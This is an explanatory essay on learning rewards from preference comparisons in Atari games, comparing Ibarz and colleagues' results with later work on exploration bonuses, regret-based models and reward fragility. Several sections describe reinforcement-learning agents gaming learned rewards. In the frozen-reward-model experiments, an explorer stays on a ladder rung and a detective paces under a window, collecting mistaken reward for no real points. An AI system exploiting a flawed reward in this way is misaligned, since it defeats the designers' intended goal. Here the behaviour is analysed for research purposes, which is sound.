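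The agent starts with imitation, training on 20,000 batches of demonstration steps while the untrained reward network outputs small random numbers. The agent then plays, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play. The reward network trains on these labels, and the agent goes through the demonstrations again, now with learned rewards. The main loop of play, labelling and reward training then runs for 500 rounds, and in each round the reward network trains on 6,250 batches of labelled pairs.

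The main loop adds 6,300 labels to the first 500, at a declining rate. After T million steps, the rate is roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), so it halves in the first 5 million steps and ends at one eleventh of its starting level. About half of the 6,300 labels come from the first 12 million of the 50 million steps. The researchers also tried schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels.

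In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues automatically generated 1,000 extra labels by pairing each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration clip as better. This rule ignores the score, so a clip of the expert crossing an empty room is labelled better than one in which the agent picks up a jewel. The learned reward then partly measures how much the screen looks like the expert's game, and they note the close relation to GAIL. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, their network also trains on thousands of ordinary comparisons.

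### What the agents scored

The table shows results with synthetic labels on the full schedule. The agent trained on the true score also used DQfD and demonstrations.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations (average) | 33,220 | 72,415 |
| Demonstrations and true score | 4,640 | 42,500 |
| Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | 3,000 | 52,000 |
| Comparisons only | no progress | no progress |

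Without demonstrations, the reward network has to learn where the points are from clips in which the agent scores, but the agent relies on the network to guide it to those points. If the agent scored in one clip in 100,000, the 13,600 clips in 6,800 pairs would include 0.14 such clips on average, so the annotator would probably never see one. The network would then learn nothing about where the points are and couldn't guide the agent there. Even the right reward might not have helped much in Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary PPO trained on the true score averages only 9 points.

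A few demonstrations are enough to break this cycle. Scores already improved significantly with 20% of the full set of demonstrations, typically a single game, and with half the set they were about as high as with all of it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, errors in the learned reward explain little of the gap between the agent and the expert. The expert outscored the agent trained on the learned reward by 30,220 points and the agent trained on the true score by 28,580, so about 95% of the gap remains when the reward is correct. Even with the true score, DQfD learned only a small part of what the expert had demonstrated.

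Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison with the true score is uneven, because the labels cover less than 1% of the agent's steps. They say DQfD would do very badly if it received the true score that rarely, though they report no numbers for this. A score of 3,000 points is respectable for so little feedback.

In Private Eye, the learned reward led to a higher score than the true one, but this doesn't mean it tracked the game's points more accurately. Imitation alone is hard to beat in this game, even for agents that train on the true score. Adding comparisons without automatic labels dropped the agent's score well below that of pure imitation. The score recovered only when the demonstrations also supplied automatic labels. These labels probably helped by keeping the agent near the expert's route. They favour screens that look like the expert's throughout the drive, including the long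 stretches where the game awards no points.

Ibarz and colleagues do not explain the damage, but one step in their procedure could cause it. Every 100,000 steps, they rescale the network's output to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. If nearly all the labels are ties, they give the network little basis for rewarding one screen more than another, and the rescaling magnifies whatever accidental differences remain. These differences may then lead the agent away from the expert's route. In line with this, the learned reward could not keep the agent on course by itself. Scores in both games dropped when the researchers gradually removed the loss that favours the expert's actions.

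### Most comparisons are ties

If 1% of clips contained points (an invented figure), a random pair would include exactly one such clip with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, or about 2%. Only about 135 of 6,800 labels would indicate that one clip is better than the other. In nearly all the rest, neither clip would contain points. Both clips would contain points in one pair out of 10,000, so on average the whole training set would have less than one pair from which the network could learn that one treasure is worth more than another. This calculation ignores the penalty that the synthetic annotator gives for the end of a game.

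Ties also make it hard to tell from the loss whether the network has learned anything. Each tie has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the average loss in this example cannot fall below 0.98 × 0.693, or 0.679, even if the network predicts all 135 informative labels perfectly. A network that gives every screen the same reward has an average loss of 0.693, which is only 0.014, or about 2%, higher.

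Ibarz and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to this floor during training in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They take this as a sign that the network fits its labels, but with this many ties, the loss of a network that had learned nothing would also stay close. Their plots of learned reward against true score are better evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from synthetic labels matches the true score reasonably well, at least in the states that the network's own agent visited.

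Choosing more informative pairs of clips did not help in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. They extended a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which had picked clips on which several reward networks disagreed. Ibarz and colleagues found that this did no better than random choice and slowed down the updates. They also asked for comparisons between two demonstration clips, to show the network more of the game, but the scores did not change.

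### Wrong labels in a game with few right ones

When the researchers corrupted synthetic labels at the human annotators' error rates of 5% to 10%, scores fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. These runs used demonstrations without the automatic labels.

The invented figures suggest why. Suppose that an annotator who makes a mistake on a tied pair picks one of the two clips at random. At an error rate of 5%, about 333 of the 6,665 ties turn into false preferences, while 128 of the 135 informative pairs keep their correct label. The false preferences then outnumber the correct ones by 2.6 to 1, or by 5.5 to 1 at an error rate of 10%. In a game where every pair differs in points, an error rate of 5% would leave 19 correct preferences for each false one.

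The signal remains because correct preferences consistently favour clips with points, while mistaken ones favour random clips and partly cancel out. But the network may still learn from accidents, such as the skull's position in clips that the annotator chose by mistake. The loss allows for random labels but does not identify which labels are mistakes.

Annotators' mistakes only partly explain why human labels worked badly in Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators also penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. The researchers had only one run with human labels, so they could not measure how much each cause contributed.

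### New agents trained on a frozen reward model

In all these runs, the reward model kept learning while its agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This happened even though a finished reward model should make the task easier, because the agent no longer has to wait for the model to learn.

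In these games, the learned reward rose steeply during training while the true score fell. The agent had already found points and gave them up for something the network rated more highly, so the learned reward was wrong, and a failure to explore would not explain the result.

A small error in the learned reward can mislead the agent if the agent can repeat it. Suppose some position earns 0.05 (one standard deviation of the rescaled reward) too much at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays there forever collects an extra 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, which is more than it would get from a key that brings a correctly learned reward of 4 once.

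Such a loophole tends to close while the reward network is still learning. The agent exploits it, clips of the exploit reach the annotator, the annotator does not prefer them, and the network lowers their reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continued labelling, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. T-REX lacks this protection because its reward is frozen.

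McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same failure in simpler environments, where they could vary the data. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent that trains on the frozen model the relearner. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps per run to 8 million. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on their reward models performed worse.

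After 8 million steps of training, the labelled clips came overwhelmingly from good play, whereas after 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to good play and gave poor guidance to a new agent, which begins by playing badly. Imitation could have a similar effect in Atari, since a sampler that starts by copying an expert rarely makes beginner's mistakes for the annotator to judge. But the researchers say it is unclear whether this causes the failures in Atari. In their small tabular environments, which have a limited number of distinct states, training the sampler for longer did not make the relearners significantly worse.

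One of these environments shows how errors arise outside the data. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns a reward only in the inner one. Samplers mostly stay inside, so few clips show the outer room, and the data hardly constrain the rewards the network assigns there. In some runs, the network gave an outer state a higher reward than any inner state. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero.

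Averaging five reward networks solved the problem: every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Each network makes different accidental errors, so the average has fewer extreme values outside the training data. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing them alone would not have shown the improvement. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network in Atari, so it is unknown whether averaging would have protected their new agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

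More informative labels might not prevent such errors. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes experiments in which the reward network learned from the exact reward for every step of an expert's play. In one gridworld, the network's output closely matched the true reward on expert play, even though it had learned a different rule. If an object that destroys the goal is then added, the learned reward leads the agent to that object, and the agent's true return is zero.

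In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure the harm as regret, the true return an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that a sufficiently small expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which an agent that optimises the learned reward has high regret. Penalising the agent for moving away from a reference policy does not remove the problem.

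A reward network with a low average error on the data can still mislead the agent, because the data and the trained agent visit different states. Suppose that one step in 10,000 in the data shows a ledge, and that the network overrates the ledge by 1 but is right about everything else. The average error is only 0.0001, yet the agent can spend all its time on the ledge. An average error below 0.0001 would rule out this mistake, but if the ledge never appeared in the data, even an average error of zero would not.

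Continued labelling can also make the learned reward worse if the network forgets its earlier training. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) adapted a simulated robot's reward model with 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing a drawer from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning on these comparisons distorted the reward over much of the state space, so badly that the robot might push the table instead of closing the drawer. The Atari procedure offers some protection because the reward network keeps training on every label collected since the start.

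### Exploration bonuses

An expert is not always available, so several researchers have tried to make the agent find informative play by itself. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward networks on the same comparisons and paid the agent for visiting states on which they disagree. Their method, RUNE, uses the reward

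r_total = r_mean + β_t · r_std,

where r_mean is the average of the three predictions and r_std is their standard deviation. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks at every training step, so the agent concentrates increasingly on the learned reward. The networks should disagree most where they have few labels. The bonus therefore sends the agent to collect clips of such states, which the annotator can then compare.

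The researchers tested RUNE with synthetic labels on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, RUNE raised the success rate from 80% to 100% with 10,000 labels. In a button-pressing task with 20,000 labels and a different base algorithm, it raised the rate from 46% to 64%. For a door-opening task, the researchers also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards. This distance shrank faster with RUNE's exploration bonus, so the bonus made the learned reward more accurate as well as improving the agent's search.

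RUNE's gains were less consistent in later tests in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025). On six Meta-World tasks, RUNE raised the average success rate of PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, from 53% to 60%, but on the door-locking task it lowered the rate from 82% to 54%. The researchers propose a different bonus, which is high for states that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's own experience. They also select pairs of clips in which the robot moves clearly and in different directions, because these are easier to judge. Together, the two changes brought the average to 97%, compared with 70% for the best version of RUNE.

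Meta-World's reward rises as the arm gets closer to completing its task, so two random clips nearly always differ and almost every label is informative. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where almost every pair is a tie, the annotator's preferences contain little information that a bonus could use. The bonus of Ni and colleagues depends on states that already appear in the preference data, so it cannot direct the agent to a key that no clip has shown. RUNE might do better, since its networks' reward predictions could be similar for familiar rooms and differ for new ones. But even at the slowest of the three decay rates that Liang and colleagues tried, its bonus halves about every 69,000 steps, so it would be practically gone long before a 50-million-step run ended.

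Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, add a bonus that does not depend on the learned reward. Their agent learns a model of its environment, imagines many sequences of H actions, and chooses the one with the highest score. The score is

Σ γ^t (r + λ_r σ_r + λ_d σ_d) + γ^H (q + λ_q σ_q),

summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1. Here r is the predicted reward at each step and q is the predicted value of the state at the end of the sequence. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, about what the environment will do next, and about that final value, and each λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Because of σ_d, an agent in a game without any known reward would still seek out situations whose outcome it cannot predict.

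Of the methods described here, this one seems the most suitable for hard-exploration games, but Nabail and colleagues also tested it on Meta-World, where their agent used the robot's own sensor readings instead of images. Once the agent has used up its budget of labels, it stops planning this way and follows an ordinary learned policy. They prove that the total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes that a small change in a state or action causes only a small change in what follows. Montezuma's Revenge violates this assumption wherever moving one more pixel causes a fatal fall.

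In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), a person scores each whole episode on a scale with several levels. The algorithm adds an optimistic margin to the predicted score, but at any point in training this margin is the same for every possible episode, apart from a cap at the highest level, so it does not steer the agent towards places it has not seen. The method also assumes that the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions. Elahi and colleagues tested it in grid worlds. In Montezuma's Revenge, if the score reflected the game's points, almost every early episode would get the lowest level, which is the same problem as having many tied comparisons.

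Other recent work concerns language models, which also learn from comparisons. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use past comparisons to compute a bonus for answers about which the model is uncertain. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that existing optimistic methods may keep collecting comparisons that do not settle the most important differences in reward, and that regret can then grow linearly for an exponentially long time. Their method chooses the comparisons that matter most for improving the policy. Over T rounds, its regret grows at most as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive setting that the designer chooses, or as T^(2/3) when β = 1.

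Li and Yan's result holds for a multi-armed bandit, where the agent can try any option at any time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to get past the ropes and the skull before it can try anything in the next room. Knowing which comparison would be most useful does not help if the agent cannot reach the states it needs to compare.

The experiments with RUNE, SENIOR, UBP2 and episode scores all use robot tasks or grid worlds, so none tests an exploration bonus for preference learning on a hard-exploration game. Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge has improved outside preference learning. The method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) first looks for high-scoring play with a tree search guided by uncertainty, then trains a policy on what the search finds. The paper reports the best results by a wide margin in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods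 without game-specific knowledge. On hard-exploration benchmarks, the search needed about a tenth as many steps as standard exploration bonuses. If such a search can run without the true score, it could supply clips from many rooms before reward learning starts. The annotator could then compare clips from different rooms in the first batch, but the labels would still have to show which rooms are worth reaching.

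## Stuck on the ladder: steps towards a goal rewarded as the goal

An agent can also come close to scoring points and then stop. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two such agents from the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer climbs a ladder on the way to a key and stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the detective moves back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding, occasionally jumping towards him and missing. Both agents collect learned reward for this, but the game gives them no points.

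Marklund and colleagues blame the way people compare clips. Someone who sees the explorer near the key expects him to take it, and so prefers that clip to one in which he is far away. The standard preference model ignores such expectations and treats the preferred clip as the one that contained more reward. The network therefore learns to reward the explorer for being near the key, which mixes value (the reward expected later) into the learned reward.

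### What the annotators rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues saw a reason to expect human annotators to do better than synthetic ones in hard-exploration games, since a person can favour a promising start long before the agent scores any points. The annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but their preferences produced what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

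The annotators were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning, and they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. By that rule, two clips without points or other visible results should tie, but the annotators evidently judged the agent's prospects as well.

The penalty for deaths that made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge fits this pattern. A death leaves the explorer with fewer lives to earn points with, so it lowers the value but not the reward. When the annotators marked deaths down, the network learned a direct penalty for dying. An agent that doesn't yet know the route to the key will die on most attempts, so it does better under this reward by not trying.

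Annotators did not always do harm by looking ahead. In Beam Rider, human labels led to a higher score than synthetic ones, and Ibarz and colleagues suspect that the annotators' implicit guidance helped. Human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Slow human labelling may have contributed to the pits. The synthetic annotator labelled new clips after every round of 100,000 agent steps, but people labelled them only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. An agent in a pit could therefore spend over a million steps there before any comparison counted against it.

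### How value gets into the reward

To show how this happens, Marklund and colleagues use a model of human choice from an earlier paper. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people compare clips by their bootstrapped return, which is the reward earned during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends:

r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

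Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a treasure. One clip shows a single step into a dead end, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. The rewards sum to −1 and −2, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the dead end. If the model also adds the value of each clip's final state, it can predict a preference for the clip that approaches the treasure, which most people would choose.

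Marklund and colleagues then prove that when people choose in this way, the standard method learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which each pair of clips shows two different moves from the same state and the pairs connect all the states with one another.

In longer clips, every step's reward counts but the value counts only once, at the end, so the network probably learns a mixture of the two. Even a small contribution from value can do harm. Suppose annotators rate the top of the ladder 4 points higher than the foot because a key worth 4 points is within reach. To fit a comparison between 25 steps at the top and 25 steps at the foot, the network must assign 4/25 = 0.16 more points to each step at the top. This difference accumulates, like the small errors that agents exploit in frozen reward models. With a discount factor of 0.99,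 an agent that stays at the top forever gains an extra 16 points, four times what the key is worth.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding the agent for changes in value, so the agent gains nothing by standing still. A learned reward function that has come to encode value rewards the agent again at every step, even when the agent stands still.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this confusion when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and it also has high-value states that are easy to revisit but whose own reward is well below average. An agent can then collect the mistaken reward at every step while rarely earning the real one.

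### A worked example

A simplified version of the problem has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, which corresponds to the ladder and gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the waiting state.

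Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always tries to move. One round then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one on the ladder and one at the goal. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except on the ladder, where it is 1 instead of −1. Repeatedly looping through the ladder and the goal earns an average learned reward of (20 + 1) / 102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying on the ladder earns 1. The agent therefore stays on the ladder and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result, even though the learned reward for the goal is 20 times that for the ladder.

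These figures are long-run averages, but staying on the ladder is still worth more when future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 100. Moving on to the goal once, then staying on the ladder after the agent next manages to leave the waiting state, is worth about 70.

The next table shows how little value the reward needs to absorb. Adding a constant to every state's value changes nothing here, so the table gives values relative to the waiting state.

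| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The ladder's value is almost as high as the goal's, because an agent on the ladder has already done all the waiting. A share of 10% is enough to raise the ladder's learned reward from −1 to nearly 1. The agent prefers to stay there once that reward exceeds 0.2, which requires a share of about 6%.

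Marklund and colleagues prove that if the reward absorbs any share of value, however small, the agent stays on the ladder when M is large enough and ε small enough. If the agent learns from the one-move comparisons described above, the reward is all value, and the agent stays on the ladder for any ε between 0 and 1 once M passes a threshold, which is 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

The proofs about the agent's behaviour cover only this example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work, and they doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of reward and value.

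### Does this explain the agent on the ladder?

They mistakenly write that the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge needs the key to complete the level and that the game ends there, so he can never return to the goal. The key opens a door to further rooms, and finishing a level leads to another one. Ibarz and colleagues used expert games that scored between 32,300 and 34,900 points, far more than any single key is worth. They also ran successive games together as one, so an agent that lost all its lives could start over and fetch the first key again.

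Both conditions still hold, but more weakly. The explorer can stand on a rung at every step, but he has to travel and take risks to collect the next reward. The experts averaged about 9 points per step, so standing on a rung that gives no reward scores well below their average.

A more serious difficulty is that both agents were probably trained on frozen reward models, which had almost certainly learned from synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues don't mention the ladder or the window in their text, but their passage on frozen reward models links to the videos. Those models came from the best run in each game, and only the experiments with synthetic labels had several runs to choose from.

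The synthetic annotator gives equal ratings to 25 steps at the top of a ladder and 25 steps at the foot. If the agent on the ladder did learn from such labels, human expectations cannot explain why it stayed there. The three-state example still applies, because it only requires a mistaken reward for the intermediate state, but the mistake must have another source.

Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents can exploit imprecise timing in the learned reward. In their plots, the learned reward matches the true score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. Because a label applies to a whole clip, the network can assign part of the key's reward to the steps before the explorer takes it. If the explorer takes the key at a random step of a 25-step clip, there are 12 such steps on average. Clips in which the explorer reaches the top of the ladder without taking the key would correct the error,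 but an expert rarely provides them, and a frozen model receives no new clips.

The network may also confuse similar images. Its input images are small and grey, so an explorer on the top rung looks much like one about to touch the key. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added noise to these images and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. Both measures make it harder for the network to base its reward on a difference of a few pixels.

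Marklund and colleagues compare the detective's pacing in Private Eye to the agent's behavior on the ladder. They infer from the detective's jumps that the learned reward function also rewards almost catching the suspect, which they class as a separate phenomenon. Visual similarity is an especially plausible explanation for the jumps, because a near miss looks like a catch whether or not it makes a catch more likely.

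Automatic labels are a third possible source, if the frozen models came from runs that used them. These labels reward places that the expert visits and the early agent does not. An expert passes through many states just before scoring, so the labels can bring value into the reward without anyone looking ahead. They could also strongly influence the reward, since in the invented example for ties, the automatic preferences would outnumber the informative synthetic ones by seven to one. It is less clear that they would favour this ladder. An expert game lasts about 3,600 steps, most of them presumably beyond the opening room, so the labels might instead train the network to rate the whole room poorly.

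A direct test would label the same clips twice, once by the points in each clip and once by those points plus the value of the final state. If new agents stayed on the ladder only with the second set of labels, that would support Marklund and colleagues' explanation. If they stayed there with both sets, timing or visual similarity would be the better explanation. A further run without the automatic labels would show how much those labels contribute.

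### Judging play by regret

For human labels, the remedy depends on what people actually judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the agent's play falls short of the best play. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V\*(s_0) − [r_0 + … + r_{T−1} + V\*(s_T)],

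where V\* is the value under the best policy. The probability that someone prefers clip A to clip B then has the same form as in the standard model, but with each clip's total reward replaced by minus its regret.

Suppose again that every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts no preference between them. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

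Knox and colleagues tested the idea on a delivery game played on a 10 × 10 grid. The driver gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences the models had not been fitted to, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the state's value rose more, which is direct evidence that they take value into account.

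The regret model's advantage was smaller when the researchers trained agents on the learned rewards. Both models consistently led to near-optimal driving with several hundred preferences, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to about 90.

These participants knew far more about their task than annotators of an unfamiliar game would. The researchers explained the rewards to the participants in dollars, let them drive and tested their understanding before using their answers. The regret model assumes that people can tell good play from bad, which is harder in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. It also requires the value under the best policy for every reward function the learning algorithm tries. Knox and colleagues approximated this value from a set of policies computed in advance, and used rewards that were weighted sums of known features, which a network learning from Atari screens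 doesn't have.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what one can infer from the actions, rather than the comparisons, of people who are still learning. Its results are theoretical. If all one knows is that a person's average loss per step shrinks to zero, one can learn to act as well as that person, but no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. A method can recover it if the person's choices become more predictable in a specific way, with better actions more likely than worse ones and the person's estimates of each action's worth converging on the truth. Even then, the observer has to know how strongly the person favours better actions.

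### When the learned function is an advantage

If people judge by regret, the standard method may do less harm than the three-state example suggests. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that the method then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and playing perfectly afterwards, minus the expected return from playing perfectly throughout. An exact advantage function is a safe reward because it equals the true reward shaped with each state's value as its potential. Under this reward, the best action in each state earns 0. In the three-state example, each step that the agent stays on the ladder has an advantage of −1.19. The penalty for the step accounts for 1 of this, and the other 0.19 is what the agent would have earned on average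 by following the best policy.

Whether the agent gets stuck therefore depends on how annotators judge a clip of an explorer standing on the top rung. The clip looks good if they judge his position, but bad if they judge his actions, because he has wasted 25 steps. The reward network's input also matters. Advantages are defined for actions, but the network of Ibarz and colleagues receives only the screen, because adding the action did not improve performance. It can detect some movement from its four frames, so it might still distinguish climbing from standing still.

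The learned advantage is only approximate, and an error may give a positive total reward to a loop, meaning any series of steps that ends where it began. Without discounting, an agent can gain unlimited reward by repeating such a loop and never finishing its task. The shortest loop is staying in the same state, for example partway to the goal. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with simply choosing the action it rates highest in each state. They ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid worlds, with synthetic preferences based on regret. The two methods performed differently in 75 trials, and in 73 of these the sign of the highest loop total predicted which method would do better. In tasks with an end, choosing the highest-rated action did better when that total was positive.

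Choosing the highest-rated action avoids the loops because the agent never adds up rewards over time. But this requires a function that rates actions, and it relies entirely on annotators recognising good play. Knox and colleagues also made the function work better as a reward by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This moved the highest reward in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games, so they had no such steps to include.

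### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy suggest fitting the reward and the annotator's value estimates at the same time. This is possible because the bootstrapped return includes the reward at every step of the clip but the value only at the end.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the explorer can climb from the foot of a ladder to the top in one step. In one clip he stands at the top for 25 steps, in a second he reaches the top only at the last step, and in a third he stays at the foot. An annotator who cares only about how close he ends up to the key rates the first two clips equally and prefers both to the third. Rewards for being at the foot or the top cannot reproduce these choices. If being at the top is rewarded more than being at the foot, the first clip gets a higher total reward than the second, and if both are rewarded equally, all three clips tie. A value for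 the final state can explain the choices without any reward for being at the top.

The annotator's expectations don't have to be correct. In the treasure example, someone might wrongly believe that the robot can leave the grid on one side and come back on the other, next to the treasure. That person would prefer the step into the dead end. A method based on advantages would assume that the person knows the grid and infer that the dead end contains something valuable. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the choice to a high value estimate, without changing the reward.

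Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and a value function together explain all of a person's choices between clips, the reward function agrees with the person's goals. The proof assumes that a reward function can express those goals, that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade in the long run. Their simulations recovered the reward even when the simulated person held false beliefs. In theory, the method also works if people only add up the rewards in each clip, because the value estimates can then be the same everywhere.

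For the same reason, it would probably not free an agent that got stuck while learning from synthetic labels. These labels include no expectations for the value function to account for, and the errors caused by timing and by similar-looking pictures would remain in the reward.

Even with human labels, removing value from the reward in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent again has to find the key by exploring, because an accurate reward for the key is zero everywhere on the way to it. A possible solution is to use the annotator's value estimates as shaping potentials, which would guide the agent up the ladder without rewarding it for staying there.

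## Seaquest and Hero: comparisons that miss the size of a reward

In Seaquest and Hero, an agent can score within seconds of starting, without the long search for a first reward that Montezuma's Revenge requires. Ibarz and colleagues also gave their agents expert demonstrations of both games, but the agents still did far worse than the same algorithm trained on the true score.

The table shows all nine games from the study. The agents with a learned reward had the demonstrations, the automatic labels and the full schedule of synthetic labels.

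| Game | Learned reward | True score | Learned as share of true | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% | 74,374 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 38 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% | 71,023 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 641 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 89,210 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 33,220 |
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% | 16,204 |
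| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 72,415 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – | −8 |

Seaquest is the clear outlier. Hero's shortfall is less unusual, since Breakout's is proportionally larger. Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the trouble in Breakout to weak demonstrations, but the Seaquest demonstrations were excellent. The expert's seven games averaged about nine minutes, so he must have surfaced for air many times, and his lowest score was 56,510. Agents that learned from comparisons alone scored about 1,000, twice the score of agents that also had the demonstrations and automatic labels.

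### Why the submarine never surfaces

Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores in Seaquest. The agent never learned to surface, because they had removed the ends of games, and the comparisons did not show how many more points a full load of divers earns than shooting an enemy.

Normally the last state of a game has a value of zero, so an agent that runs out of air loses all the points it could still have earned. In these experiments the agent could go on shooting in the next game, and it received only a small penalty in place of the ending. Suppose each trip to the surface takes as long as firing five shots, and the game ends after the third drowning with a penalty worth ten shots. An agent that skips three trips gains 15 shots and loses 10, so drowning leaves it five shots ahead.

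This problem comes from the set-up. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) introduced the practice of removing episode endings, because they reveal something about the task even when the agent can't see the score. A designer who doesn't mind revealing this information could restore the endings or raise the penalty.

Using human annotators does not solve the problem. The 2017 instructions told them that running out of air was "very bad" and that shooting enemies was "good", but an annotator who prefers one clip to another has no way to record how strong that preference is. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the failure to surface limited the scores in every set-up they tried.

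### Right order, wrong sizes

Comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing a 10-point clip with a 100-point clip. Ibarz and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty of learning from preferences, and restoring the game endings would not remove it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shot is worth 20 points and a rescue (delivering six divers) is worth 300. A rescue takes as long as ten shots, and a clip fits at most two shots. The reward network has learned to give 1 for a shot and 3 for a rescue.

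| | True score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 20 | 1 |
| Two shots (the most in one clip) | 40 | 2 |
| One rescue | 300 | 3 |
| Ten shots | 200 | 10 |

The network ranks every possible pair of clips correctly, with a rescue above two shots, two shots above one, and one above none. But the agent has to choose between making a rescue and shooting for the same length of time. The rescue is worth more than the shooting in the true score, 300 points to 200, but less in the learned reward, 3 to 10.

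Comparing 1.7-second clips can't teach the network how large the reward for a rescue should be. If a clip fits only two shots, ten shots take about 8.5 seconds, so the annotator never gets to compare ten shots with a rescue. A clip of the rescue shows the agent earning the points but not the long trip to collect the divers. To fit the labels, the network only has to give a rescue a higher reward than two shots, but the agent won't go for the divers unless a rescue earns more than ten shots.

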